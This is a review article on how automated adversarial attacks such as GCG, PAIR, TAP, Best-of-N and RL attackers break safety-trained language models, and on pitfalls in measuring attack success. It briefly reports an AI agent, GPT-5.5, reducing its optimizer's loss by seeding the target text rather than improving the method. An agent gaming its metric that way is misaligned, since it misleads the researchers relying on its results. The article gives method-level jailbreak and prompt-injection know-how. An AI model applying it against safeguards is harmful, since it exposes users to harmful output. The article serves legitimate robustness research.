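# What Automated Adversarial Attacks Reveal About How Safety Training Generalizes

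## Safety training, adversarial inputs and how success is measured

Adversarial attacks on language models are inputs designed, often using a search program, to make a model do what its developers trained it not to do. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse most requests for harmful help, but since 2023 researchers have repeatedly used automated search to find inputs that make safety-trained models comply. These inputs are a security problem, but they are also evidence about how safety training generalizes, because a model learns to refuse from a limited set of examples and an attack shows how it behaves outside that set.

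### From predicting tokens to refusing requests

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws a stop token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each depending on the request and the response so far. Since the draw is normally random, the same request can get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the draw less random, so the software picks the most likely token more often.

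The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers choose a loss, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text they want, so the loss is high when that text is improbable. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and training uses it to adjust the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss. Someone who holds the weights fixed can use the same calculation on the input to estimate how changing the request would change the loss on a chosen response. Gradient-based attacks start from that estimate.

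*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes the usual sequence of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across enormous amounts of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations and then adjusting it towards preferred responses. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests while still answering acceptable ones. The model usually refuses with a stock apology. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) gives "I'm sorry, but as a large language model I can't do that" as a typical example.

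The similarity of refusals to one another may be a weakness. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that refusals vary little in wording and depend on little in the request beyond a coarse signal of harm, so the model learns them as a special case rather than a broad skill. The paper compares training on one fixed refusal with training on one fixed, irrelevant sentence and with training on safety responses specific to each prompt. Training on the fixed refusal resembled training the model to give the same output regardless of input. Because that refusal never varied, the result is weaker evidence about models trained on varied refusals.

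### Misgeneralization and unfamiliar inputs

A model misgeneralizes when its behaviour on inputs unlike the training examples departs from what its developers meant the training to teach. Goal misgeneralization is a narrower term from work on agents that learn by reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a game-playing agent trained with rewards for collecting coins. Outside its training conditions, the agent could still solve the levels but no longer pursued the coin. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires that the system remain able to achieve the intended goal while behaving consistently with a different one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralization, where the system becomes incompetent in the new setting.

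The wider sense is enough for safety training, because we can observe that a chat model has stopped refusing without attributing a goal to it. The contrast with incompetence still matters in practice, because an attacked model may give competent harmful help or may produce nonsense that happens not to be a refusal.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes up Wei and colleagues' explanation for why refusal can fail where other abilities hold up, which they called mismatched generalization. A model learns general abilities from vast and varied data but learns safety from much less, so it can understand kinds of request that it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues also described competing objectives, where a prompt's wording makes the model's training to be helpful outweigh its training to be safe. This can happen on fairly familiar inputs, so a successful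 attack is not necessarily a case of misgeneralization.

It also matters how an input came to differ from the training data. Someone may have optimized it against the model under test, so it shows the worst that a particular search could find and may be a string no ordinary user would type. It may belong to a family of attack that the safety training did not cover, such as an unfamiliar role-play or encoding, but not be tuned to this model. Or it may be an ordinary request in another tense, language or setting that nobody designed as an attack. Whether protection against one of these carries over to the others has to be tested.

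The effects of ordinary changes in how a model is used are easy to underrate. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that refusal learned in text does not always carry over when a language model controls a robot, although the study gave each task a single wording and ran few trials per condition. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) regard some gap between training and use as inevitable because developers post-train models on curated sets of tasks.

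An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. Jain and colleagues add a gray-box setting, in which the model's parameters and key parts of the defence stay hidden. Image research limits how far an attacker may alter a picture, because the altered picture should look normal to a person. Jain and colleagues question using the same kind of limit for prompts, since nobody inspects most of them, and propose limiting the attacker's computing budget instead.

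### Adversarial examples up to mid-2023

The discovery that search can find such failures predates chat models by a decade. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a study of image classifiers. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that made the network assign l to x + r, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. Solving this exactly is generally infeasible, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss on the wrong label, and searched for the smallest weight on size at which the label flipped. They found a solution for every sample on every network they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labels a series of quite different altered pictures "ostrich".

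Random noise does far less damage than optimized changes. On handwritten digits, optimized changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. A network can therefore usually classify altered versions of an image correctly and still fail on one very close to the original that random sampling would almost never find.

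Some of the altered images also fooled other networks. Images altered to fool one small network produced a 20.3% error rate on a smaller one, which made no errors on images with somewhat larger random noise. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers share this weakness, which many readers had taken for a flaw of deep networks in particular. The paper interpreted these results as evidence that a classifier can do excellently on a test set without having learned the concepts behind the labels.

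Text is harder to attack this way because tokens are discrete and can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used an approximation to search for a trigger, a short sequence of tokens that would push a model towards a chosen output whatever text accompanied it. They began with a repeated filler word and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each trigger token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. For a replacement token with embedding e′ in place of e, the estimated change in loss is (e′ − e) · ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient averaged over a batch of texts. This estimate let them rank the entire vocabulary with little computation. They then measured the actual loss for the most promising candidates, kept the best and repeated the process.

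The search needed white-box access. It was tested on SNLI, a dataset where a model must decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Adding a single word cut accuracy on the implied pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. The words also worked against a model that wasn't used in the search, partly because they matched known biases in the dataset. The attack had uncovered a shortcut that several models had learned from the same data.

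Chat models at first seemed more resistant to attack. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) ran two existing automatic text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, against Vicuna, an open chat model with alignment training. Each attack could alter up to 30 tokens and needed only to make the model produce a short toxic phrase. The attacks succeeded between 0% and 8% of the time, depending on the method and the position of the altered tokens. ARCA succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2, an older model without alignment training.

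The attacks might have failed because Vicuna was robust or because the attacks were weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce a particular rare token, then had the automated attacks search the same space. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA solved only 30.6%. Because the attacks usually missed solutions that existed, their failure was poor evidence that a model was safe.

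The suspicion grew stronger when the attack succeeded 100% of the time against open models that accept both images and text, where the search can adjust pixels smoothly. The team conjectured that a better text search would break text-only models too. The following month, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a gradient-guided search for suffixes, confirmed this.

### What counts as a success

An attack success rate can be low because the attack is weak, or high because successes are counted leniently. The rate depends on which requests the researchers choose, how many responses they sample for each, and which judge they use. The judge is the rule, model or panel that decides whether a response counts as harmful compliance.

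The simplest judge checks a response against a list of refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if none appear. This takes little compute and is reproducible, but it counts gibberish as a success along with harmful help. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a rubric for a model judge. The judge marks whether the response refuses, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. A refusal scores 0. Otherwise, the score is the average of the two ratings after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A response with a 4 and a 3 gets 0.625, while an incoherent one with two 1s gets 0, the same as a refusal.

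Suppose an attack yields one response to each of 100 requests. Forty responses contain no refusal phrase, but only 15 give substantive harmful help. The success rate for the same responses is 40% if measured by phrase matching and 15% if measured by a careful judge.

Real gaps between scoring methods can be much wider. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate on three small open models was 96.0% when judged by phrase matching and 2.7% when judged by a model following the StrongREJECT rubric. They read the 50 final responses selected from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Souly and colleagues compared judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated harmfulness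 by 0.484 on average, while their rubric overstated it by 0.012. Phrase matching also tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. One reason is that attacks that get past safety training often make the model less competent.

Studies disagree about how far model judges can be trusted. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on 400 human-labelled responses. StrongREJECT matched the human labels 89.5% of the time, and the HarmBench classifier, a model trained specifically for the task, matched them 88.3% of the time. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels and found that several judges, including HarmBench's, performed close to chance.

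Much of the disagreement comes from how the samples were chosen. The second study labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals, and it balanced harmful and harmless cases for its accuracy figures. Its result therefore does not estimate a judge's accuracy in everyday use. But the finding is hard to dismiss, because flagged responses are the ones counted in a reported success rate.

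Errors of this kind also distort comparisons between models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the expected measured success rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge's TPR and FPR differ between the models, the measured rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other.

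### One response or many

Researchers also use different denominators when they report success rates. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes a rate averaged over all attempts from one that counts a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds. Angell and colleagues calculate both kinds of figure from ten responses, using the mean judge score as a jailbreak's strength and the maximum as its success.

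If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In the worked example, p is 0.15 under the careful judge, so the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. Under phrase matching, it is 99%. But requests are rarely equally vulnerable. If half of them never succeed and the other half succeed twice as often as the average, the best-of-ten rates fall sharply even though the single-attempt rates stay the same.

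| Judge | One response per request | Best of ten, all requests equally vulnerable | Best of ten, half the requests never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 40% | 99% | 50% |
| Substantive harmful help | 15% | 80% | 49% |

Published comparisons have mixed these quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one in which a new method scored 89% and GCG scored 31%, but the new method could pick the best of 392 responses per request, while GCG had only one. With 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers also found that asking Llama 2 7B Chat each plain request 50 times at a high temperature, with no attack, produced a success rate of 83%. Some benchmark requests are hardly harmful, which inflates the figures further. Of ten supposedly forbidden political requests in one widely used set, the researchers judged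 only one a clear violation of the relevant policy.

Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 40% of requests when each is tried ten times independently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

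Some of the effect of repetition is still real. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 50 unaltered harmful requests, 100 times each. Every request got at least one response without a refusal phrase, and half got at least one that passed the StrongREJECT rubric, though an informal reading by hand lowered that share to about 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will always refuse, but how much this matters depends on the resources the extra attempts require. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that complies at once with one that resists nine attempts and complies on the tenth. Both have a 100% attack success rate when ten attempts are allowed.

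## Gradient-guided search for adversarial suffixes

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, the stronger text search that Carlini and colleagues had expected. GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that the algorithm alters until the model complies. Zou, Wang and colleagues took nearly every component from earlier work and attributed the attack's success to how they combined them.

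### An affirmative opening as the target

A search needs a number to minimize, and Zou and colleagues used one that falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its response with an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. They targeted only these first words because they expected a model that had started to comply to continue, a tendency Carlini and colleagues had also relied on. The restatement matters because a suffix could otherwise make "Sure" likely by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke. Another option is to raise the probability of a complete harmful answer chosen in advance, but a request usually has many possible answers, and the chosen one may be very unlikely for the model under attack.

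Let x be the request, s the suffix and t₁, …, t_H the tokens of the target opening. The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

L(s) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x, s) = −Σ log p(t_h | x, s, t₁, …, t_{h−1})

A loss of 0 means the model is certain to open this way, and a loss of 0.7 means it does so about half the time. The loss is quick to compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything. One forward pass (a single run of the model) over the request, suffix and target together gives the probability of every target token.

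### Proposing swaps and testing them

GCG starts from a meaningless filler, 20 tokens long in the original experiments, and changes one token at a time. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 for the current token and 0 everywhere else. A real input can't contain a fraction of a token, but the loss can still be calculated for fractional values, so it has a gradient with respect to this vector, with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry estimates how the loss would change if the input contained a little of that token at that position. The entries rank the candidates at a position in the same order as Wallace and colleagues' estimate, (e′ − e) · ∇L, because the term for the current token is the same for every candidate. *HotFlip* (2017) used such gradients to fool text classifiers by changing single characters.

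The estimate is linear, so it is reliable only for changes much smaller than replacing a whole token. Suppose embeddings had one dimension, the current token sat at 0, and the loss at x were (x − 1)². At the current token, the loss is 1 and its slope is −2. For a token at 1, the gradient predicts a fall of 2, but the loss falls by only 1. For a token at 3, it predicts a fall of 6, so this token ranks above the token at 1, but the loss would rise from 1 to 4. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes a related weakness in GCG, which can rank a token highly because its embedding is far away, even if it lies in a poor direction. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) calls the gradient "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a swap.

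GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps. At each of the 20 positions, it keeps the 256 tokens with the most promising gradient entries, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. It picks 512 of these at random, builds the corresponding suffixes and computes the exact loss of each. The suffix with the lowest loss becomes the starting point for the next step. The algorithm is greedy because it takes the best sampled swap without looking ahead. It makes the swap even if all 512 candidates are worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

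Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps and tested 512 candidates at each, so a run takes 256,000 forward evaluations. The gradients add little computation, since each step needs only one backward pass. With the 32,000-token vocabulary of Vicuna and Llama 2, a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps, and GCG tests fewer than one in a thousand of them at each step. Testing every swap at just one step would take more than twice as many evaluations as a whole GCG run. But GCG is still slow, and in *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) spent 122 hours attacking 100 requests separately on Llama 2 7B Chat, or a little over an hour on each.

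### A small change from AutoPrompt

GCG's closest predecessor is *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which was designed to find out what language models know without retraining them, not to study safety. It searched for trigger tokens that would help a model fill in a blank correctly. The triggers looked like nonsense, but with them the model RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91% accuracy, compared with 85% using a handwritten prompt.

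Like GCG, AutoPrompt shortlists tokens by gradient and then measures the real effect of each. But it chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG tests swaps across all positions. Zou and colleagues gave both algorithms the same number of evaluations per step. They tried to make the model reproduce 100 harmful strings exactly. They also tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviours, counting any reasonable attempt to comply as a success, and looked for a single suffix that would work on many requests.

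| Test | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | Vicuna 7B | 25% | 88% |
| Exact harmful string | Llama 2 7B Chat | 3% | 57% |
| Harmful behaviour, suffix made for that request | Vicuna 7B | 95% | 99% |
| Harmful behaviour, suffix made for that request | Llama 2 7B Chat | 45% | 56% |
| Unseen harmful behaviour, one shared suffix | Vicuna 7B | 98% | 98% |
| Unseen harmful behaviour, one shared suffix | Llama 2 7B Chat | 35% | 84% |

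The choice of position probably matters because many positions offer no useful swap at a given step, and AutoPrompt can spend the whole step on one of them. GCG also does better than AutoPrompt when the target output is random tokens instead of harmful text. *Claudini* (2026) compares more than 30 attack algorithms on this task with a fixed computing budget. The average loss across five models was 4.43 for GCG and 9.24 for AutoPrompt.

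Carlini and colleagues had succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna with ARCA, a refinement of AutoPrompt. Yet in Zou and colleagues' experiments, AutoPrompt, by then three years old, elicited 95 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna when it was used to optimize for an affirmative opening. The experiments are not directly comparable, because Carlini and colleagues required a particular toxic phrase after a harmless conversation, while Zou and colleagues' requests already asked for the harmful content. Still, much of Vicuna's apparent resistance seems to have come from the target the earlier attackers chose. Zou and colleagues' better optimizer improved results most on the harder tasks, which were eliciting exact strings and attacking Llama 2.

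Zou and colleagues suggest that nobody had combined these techniques sooner because earlier text attacks mostly targeted classifiers. Adding junk text to a classifier's input proves little, since it may change the correct label, so researchers worked on keeping the altered text close to the original. That constraint is unnecessary when trying to stop a chat model from refusing, because the model is supposed to refuse a harmful request no matter what text is added to it.

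### One suffix for many requests

To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues optimized one string over 25 requests, each with its own target opening and loss. The algorithm limits the size of each request's gradient so that none dominates, sums the gradients to form the shortlist, and keeps the candidate with the lowest total loss. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with all 25. The total can also include losses from several models, and suffixes optimized this way worked on some commercial models whose weights the researchers could not see.

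On Llama 2, the shared suffix succeeded on 84% of 100 unseen requests, while suffixes tailored to single requests succeeded on 56% of theirs. Liao and Sun found a wider gap on the same model, 39% against 1%, although they had chosen more than half of their test requests from those that had resisted tailored suffixes. Optimizing for many requests at once may steer the search away from strings that suit only one target sentence. The shared search was also faster in Liao and Sun's tests, taking 6 hours instead of 122.

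Suffixes can be somewhat universal even when they are not optimized to be. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines more than 1,000 suffixes, each made for a single request to Gemma 2. Most worked on over 2% of the harmful requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Since the suffixes weren't optimized for those other requests, they must be acting on something the requests have in common, and the obvious candidate is the model's tendency to refuse them.

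### Why a likely opening may not lead to a harmful answer

GCG returns the suffix with the lowest loss, but the loss can be low while the model still refuses. For example, suppose that for a ten-token target, the model gives the first token a probability of 0.1 and each later one 0.99 with suffix A, but gives all ten a probability of 0.75 with suffix B. Suffix A has the lower loss, 2.4 against 2.9. But if a refusal word takes most of the remaining 0.9 at the first token, always picking the most likely token will produce a refusal with A and the full affirmative opening with B.

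Liao and Sun found this pattern in real runs on Llama 2, where low-loss suffixes often failed because the first token remained unlikely. They then tried every candidate that GCG had tested, instead of only the one it finally selected, and the share of 30 requests they could break rose from 20% to 77%. Some of that rise comes from making many thousands of attempts. However, an average of about 12,000 different suffixes worked for each broken request, so occasional false positives from the judge are unlikely to explain most of the rise.

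Even a model that produces the affirmative opening may not go on to help. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) labelled 800 responses that GCG had elicited from four models. As the loss fell, outright refusals became rarer, but more answers stopped after the opening or didn't address the request. One treated a request about planting a bomb as a gardening question. The overall failure rate stayed above 80% however low the loss went. Failures remained common even when they wrote the opening into the response themselves, which is equivalent to reducing the loss to zero. Gemma 2 rarely refused outright under attack, but it almost always gave an incomplete or unfaithful answer. The assumption that a model will go on to help after an affirmative opening had become less reliable as models changed.

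The standard opening also fits some models poorly. Llama 3, for example, tends to begin with "Here" rather than "Sure". For each model, Zhu and colleagues chose openings that the model was likely to produce and then follow with a full answer. With these openings, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 16% to 70%, and to 80% when the search could write the whole prompt instead of only a suffix. They concluded that safety training had not generalized to all the ways a harmful answer can begin, which fits other evidence that this training mainly affects the first words of a response.

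### Scoring the whole response

The alternative is to do without a fixed opening. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give an example in which GCG raised the probability of the target opening on Gemma 1.1 7B above 60%, only for the model to complete the response harmlessly. They let a judge score whole responses and searched for the suffix that maximizes the expected score:

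E[R(y)], with y drawn from p(y | x, s)

Here R(y) is the judge's harmfulness score for response y, between 0 and 1. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the expected score is the probability of a harmful response. The gradient of the expected score is E[R(y) ∇ log p(y | x, s)], so the search can sample responses and make each one more likely in proportion to its score. Geisler and colleagues subtract the average score of the other samples from each response's score, so the search makes a response more likely if it scores above that average and less likely if it scores below.

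This objective is closer to GCG's than it looks. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* that the gradient of log E[R(y)] is the average gradient of log p(y | x, s) when y is drawn from the reweighted distribution π(y) = p(y | x, s) R(y) / E[R(y)]. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.98, gives a harmful response scoring 1 with probability 0.015, and gives a milder one scoring 0.4 with probability 0.005. The expected score is 0.017, and π puts 88% of the weight on the more harmful response and 12% on the milder one. GCG in effect replaces this mixture, which changes as the suffix changes, with one target that a person chose beforehand.

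In the same example, four sampled responses would all be refusals 92% of the time, which makes the method hard to start because the search has no harmful response to steer toward. Geisler and colleagues addressed this by adding the affirmative opening to the samples and reusing any harmful response the model had already produced.

On 200 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with one response per request, the new objective raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. It also raised the rate from 2% to 23% on a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt the internal activity behind harmful output. The 50% in the paper's abstract comes from a test that included only requests on which an attack had already broken the undefended model, and that used the responses from that attack as a starting point.

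The HarmBench classifier both guided this search and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from responses it wrongly counted as successes. A second experiment partly addresses this concern. Geisler and colleagues applied their objective to PGD, an attack that treats the choice of token as continuous during the search, and used a different judge to guide it. Success on Llama 3 8B rose by less than in the first experiment, from 57% to 69%, but it rose on all five models they tested.

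They also tested how much the gradient contributes. On Llama 3 8B, proposing swaps at random was always worse than proposing them with a gradient. But random swaps beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin when the new objective was used to choose among them. In that test, how the search scored candidates mattered more than how it proposed them. *ECHO* (2026) uses no gradients and guides the search only by how harmful the full response is.

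### Optimizers designed by AI agents

People had designed all these algorithms and usually tested them with default settings. *Claudini* used AI agents to design new ones. It gave Claude Opus 4.6, running as a coding agent, the code and results of 33 published attacks and a fixed computing budget. The agent wrote an optimizer, tested it, read the result and tried again, for 100 experiments. Each optimizer had to make a model output ten random tokens, so that it couldn't benefit from the meaning of its target. For comparison, *Claudini* also tuned the settings of 25 of the published attacks with Optuna, an automatic tuning program.

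On targets the agent had not seen, its two best algorithms had an average loss of 1.85 across five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned attack from the literature. On Llama 2 7B, however, a tuned version of plain GCG did better than the agent's two best algorithms, with a loss of 3.05 compared with their 4.17 and 4.49.

The team then tried the agents' algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model adversarially trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the model processes. Each of 50 tests put a harmless instruction in the trusted part of the input and a malicious one with an optimized suffix in the untrusted part. The attack succeeded if the model output one particular word. The best algorithms from Claude and from another model, Kimi K2.6, succeeded in every test, while the strongest tuned attack from the literature succeeded in 82%. The agents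 had developed their algorithms on other models without any prompt injection tests, but the algorithms still needed access to Meta-SecAlign's weights to find suffixes. The target word was also harmless, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model would have given harmful help.

*Claudini* is more informative about how researchers measure robustness. An earlier version of the paper reported a 56% success rate for the best existing attack on the same model. Anyone relying on that figure would have thought the defence stopped almost half of all attacks. The agents reached 100% without a conceptual breakthrough, mostly by recombining published techniques and tuning their settings. When Claude started with only GCG, its best training loss on one model was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it started with the full library. Another agent, GPT-5.5, noticed that it could start the search with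 the target text already in the suffix. This reduced the loss without improving the optimizer, and the team left it out of the main comparison.

*Claudini* argues that a new defence should have to withstand automated attack design before anyone believes claims about its robustness. Published attack success rates should be read with the same caution, because a low rate for GCG with default settings and a fixed target opening is roughly a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. For Llama 3 8B, the rate doubled when Geisler and colleagues changed the objective.

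## Search without gradients, and results on current models

GCG needs a model's weights to compute gradients, and most leading developers keep those weights secret. But gradients matter less than GCG's design suggests. Geisler and colleagues found that random token swaps, selected with a better score, could beat ordinary GCG. An attacker who can only send prompts and score the responses can still run a search. The main methods differ in what they send, what score they get and what they change before the next attempt.

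| Attack | What goes into the target model | What score comes back | What changes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | The request with a suffix | Probability of an affirmative first word | The suffix, if the score improved |
| Best-of-N | A randomly altered copy of the request | A judge's verdict on the response | Nothing; the program draws a new copy |
| PAIR | A prompt written by an attacker model | A judge's verdict on the response | The attacker's record of past attempts, and so its next prompt |
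| TAP | Several prompts written by an attacker model | A rating of each response | The set of prompts kept for further revision |
| Reinforcement learning | A prompt written by an attacker model | Probability that the response is harmful | The attacker's weights |

### The search loops

Some commercial interfaces report the log-probabilities of likely next tokens. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used these numbers to guide random search. They put each request into a handwritten prompt and added a suffix of 25 tokens. At each step, the program changed a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix and kept the change only if it made the response more likely to begin with a word such as "Sure". The search ran for up to 10,000 steps. A suffix that worked on an easy request was often a good starting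 point for a harder one.

With the prompt adapted to each model, the attack succeeded on all 50 test requests against GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and R2D2, a model trained to withstand GCG. These are all models from 2024 or earlier. The handwritten prompt also contributed to these results, since it succeeded every time on GPT-3.5 Turbo without any search.

Best-of-N needs only the text of the model's response. In the version described in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), a program randomly changes characters in a request while keeping it legible, sends the altered copy, and has a judge check the response. If the judge finds nothing harmful, the program tries another random copy. It doesn't use earlier results to choose new changes, so the judge's verdict only determines when it stops.

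*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which uses failed attempts to revise its prompts. In the original version, an attacker language model writes a prompt meant to achieve a harmful objective, the target responds, and a judge decides whether the response is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker gets the prompt, the response and the verdict, and writes a new prompt. The target receives each prompt without the earlier exchanges.

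Chao and colleagues ran 30 such conversations per request with at most three prompts in each, so the target received no more than 90 prompts. PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests against Vicuna, using ten prompts on average when it succeeded. GCG succeeded on 56% under the same judge, after about 256,000 evaluations per request. PAIR also succeeded on 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. Many short conversations generally worked well, which suggests that fresh starts contributed more to the success than long revision did.

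*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). In each round, the attacker model writes several variations of every prompt it has kept. An evaluator model discards the ones that look unlikely to work, the target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers. The highest-scoring prompts go into the next round. TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with GPT-4, using 28.8 queries on average, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for PAIR. Most of the improvement came from branching. When the attacker could write only one variation per round, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, success stayed within 12% of the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries.

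PAIR and TAP start from scratch on every request, whereas reinforcement learning puts most of the effort into training an attacker beforehand. (Other researchers generate prompts with diffusion language models.) The attacker writes a prompt, the victim responds, and a classifier's estimate of the probability that the response is harmful becomes the reward. Training then adjusts the attacker's weights to increase

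E[probability of harm] − β · KL(attacker ‖ reference model)

The KL term measures how far the attacker's prompts have drifted from what an ordinary language model would write, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Training can make each later attempt far more effective. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an attacker trained to jailbreak another AI agent succeeded on 67.0% of attempts at difficult tasks it had not seen in training, compared with 1.7% for an attacker that had only received instructions. The expected number of attempts before a first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3.

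A trained attacker may also keep finding the same weakness. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from an earlier method, based on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which kept rewording a question about where somebody lived. The paper's new method periodically fine-tunes the victim to refuse the prompts found so far and resets the attacker, so that the old prompts stop earning rewards. In a comparison on small open models, the new method's prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time on a victim fine-tuned against the GFlowNet prompts, while the GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time on a victim fine-tuned against the new method's prompts. An attacker can evidently have a high success rate and still miss many weaknesses.

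### How success grows with attempts

If independent attempts each succeed 1% of the time, a hundred of them will succeed at least once 63% of the time, and a thousand almost always. Measured curves climb much more slowly. On 159 requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Best-of-N succeeded on 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. If all the requests had been equally vulnerable, a rate of 41% after 100 attempts would have meant 99.5% after 1,000. Hughes and colleagues read every flagged response themselves, so judge errors are unlikely to account for much of the 78%. They found that many of their curves roughly followed a power law,

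−log(success rate) = aN^−b

where N is the number of attempts and a and b depend on the model. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a b of about 0.28. Fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text.

The power law appears only in the average across requests, because requests differ so much in difficulty. On any one request, the chance that every attempt fails should shrink exponentially, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in the Best-of-N data. Attacks succeed on the easy requests almost at once, and later gains have to come from ever harder ones. If a third of requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt, a third have 0.1% and a third have 0.001%, the average success rate is 37% after 100 attempts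 and 70% after 10,000, not far from the figures for Claude.

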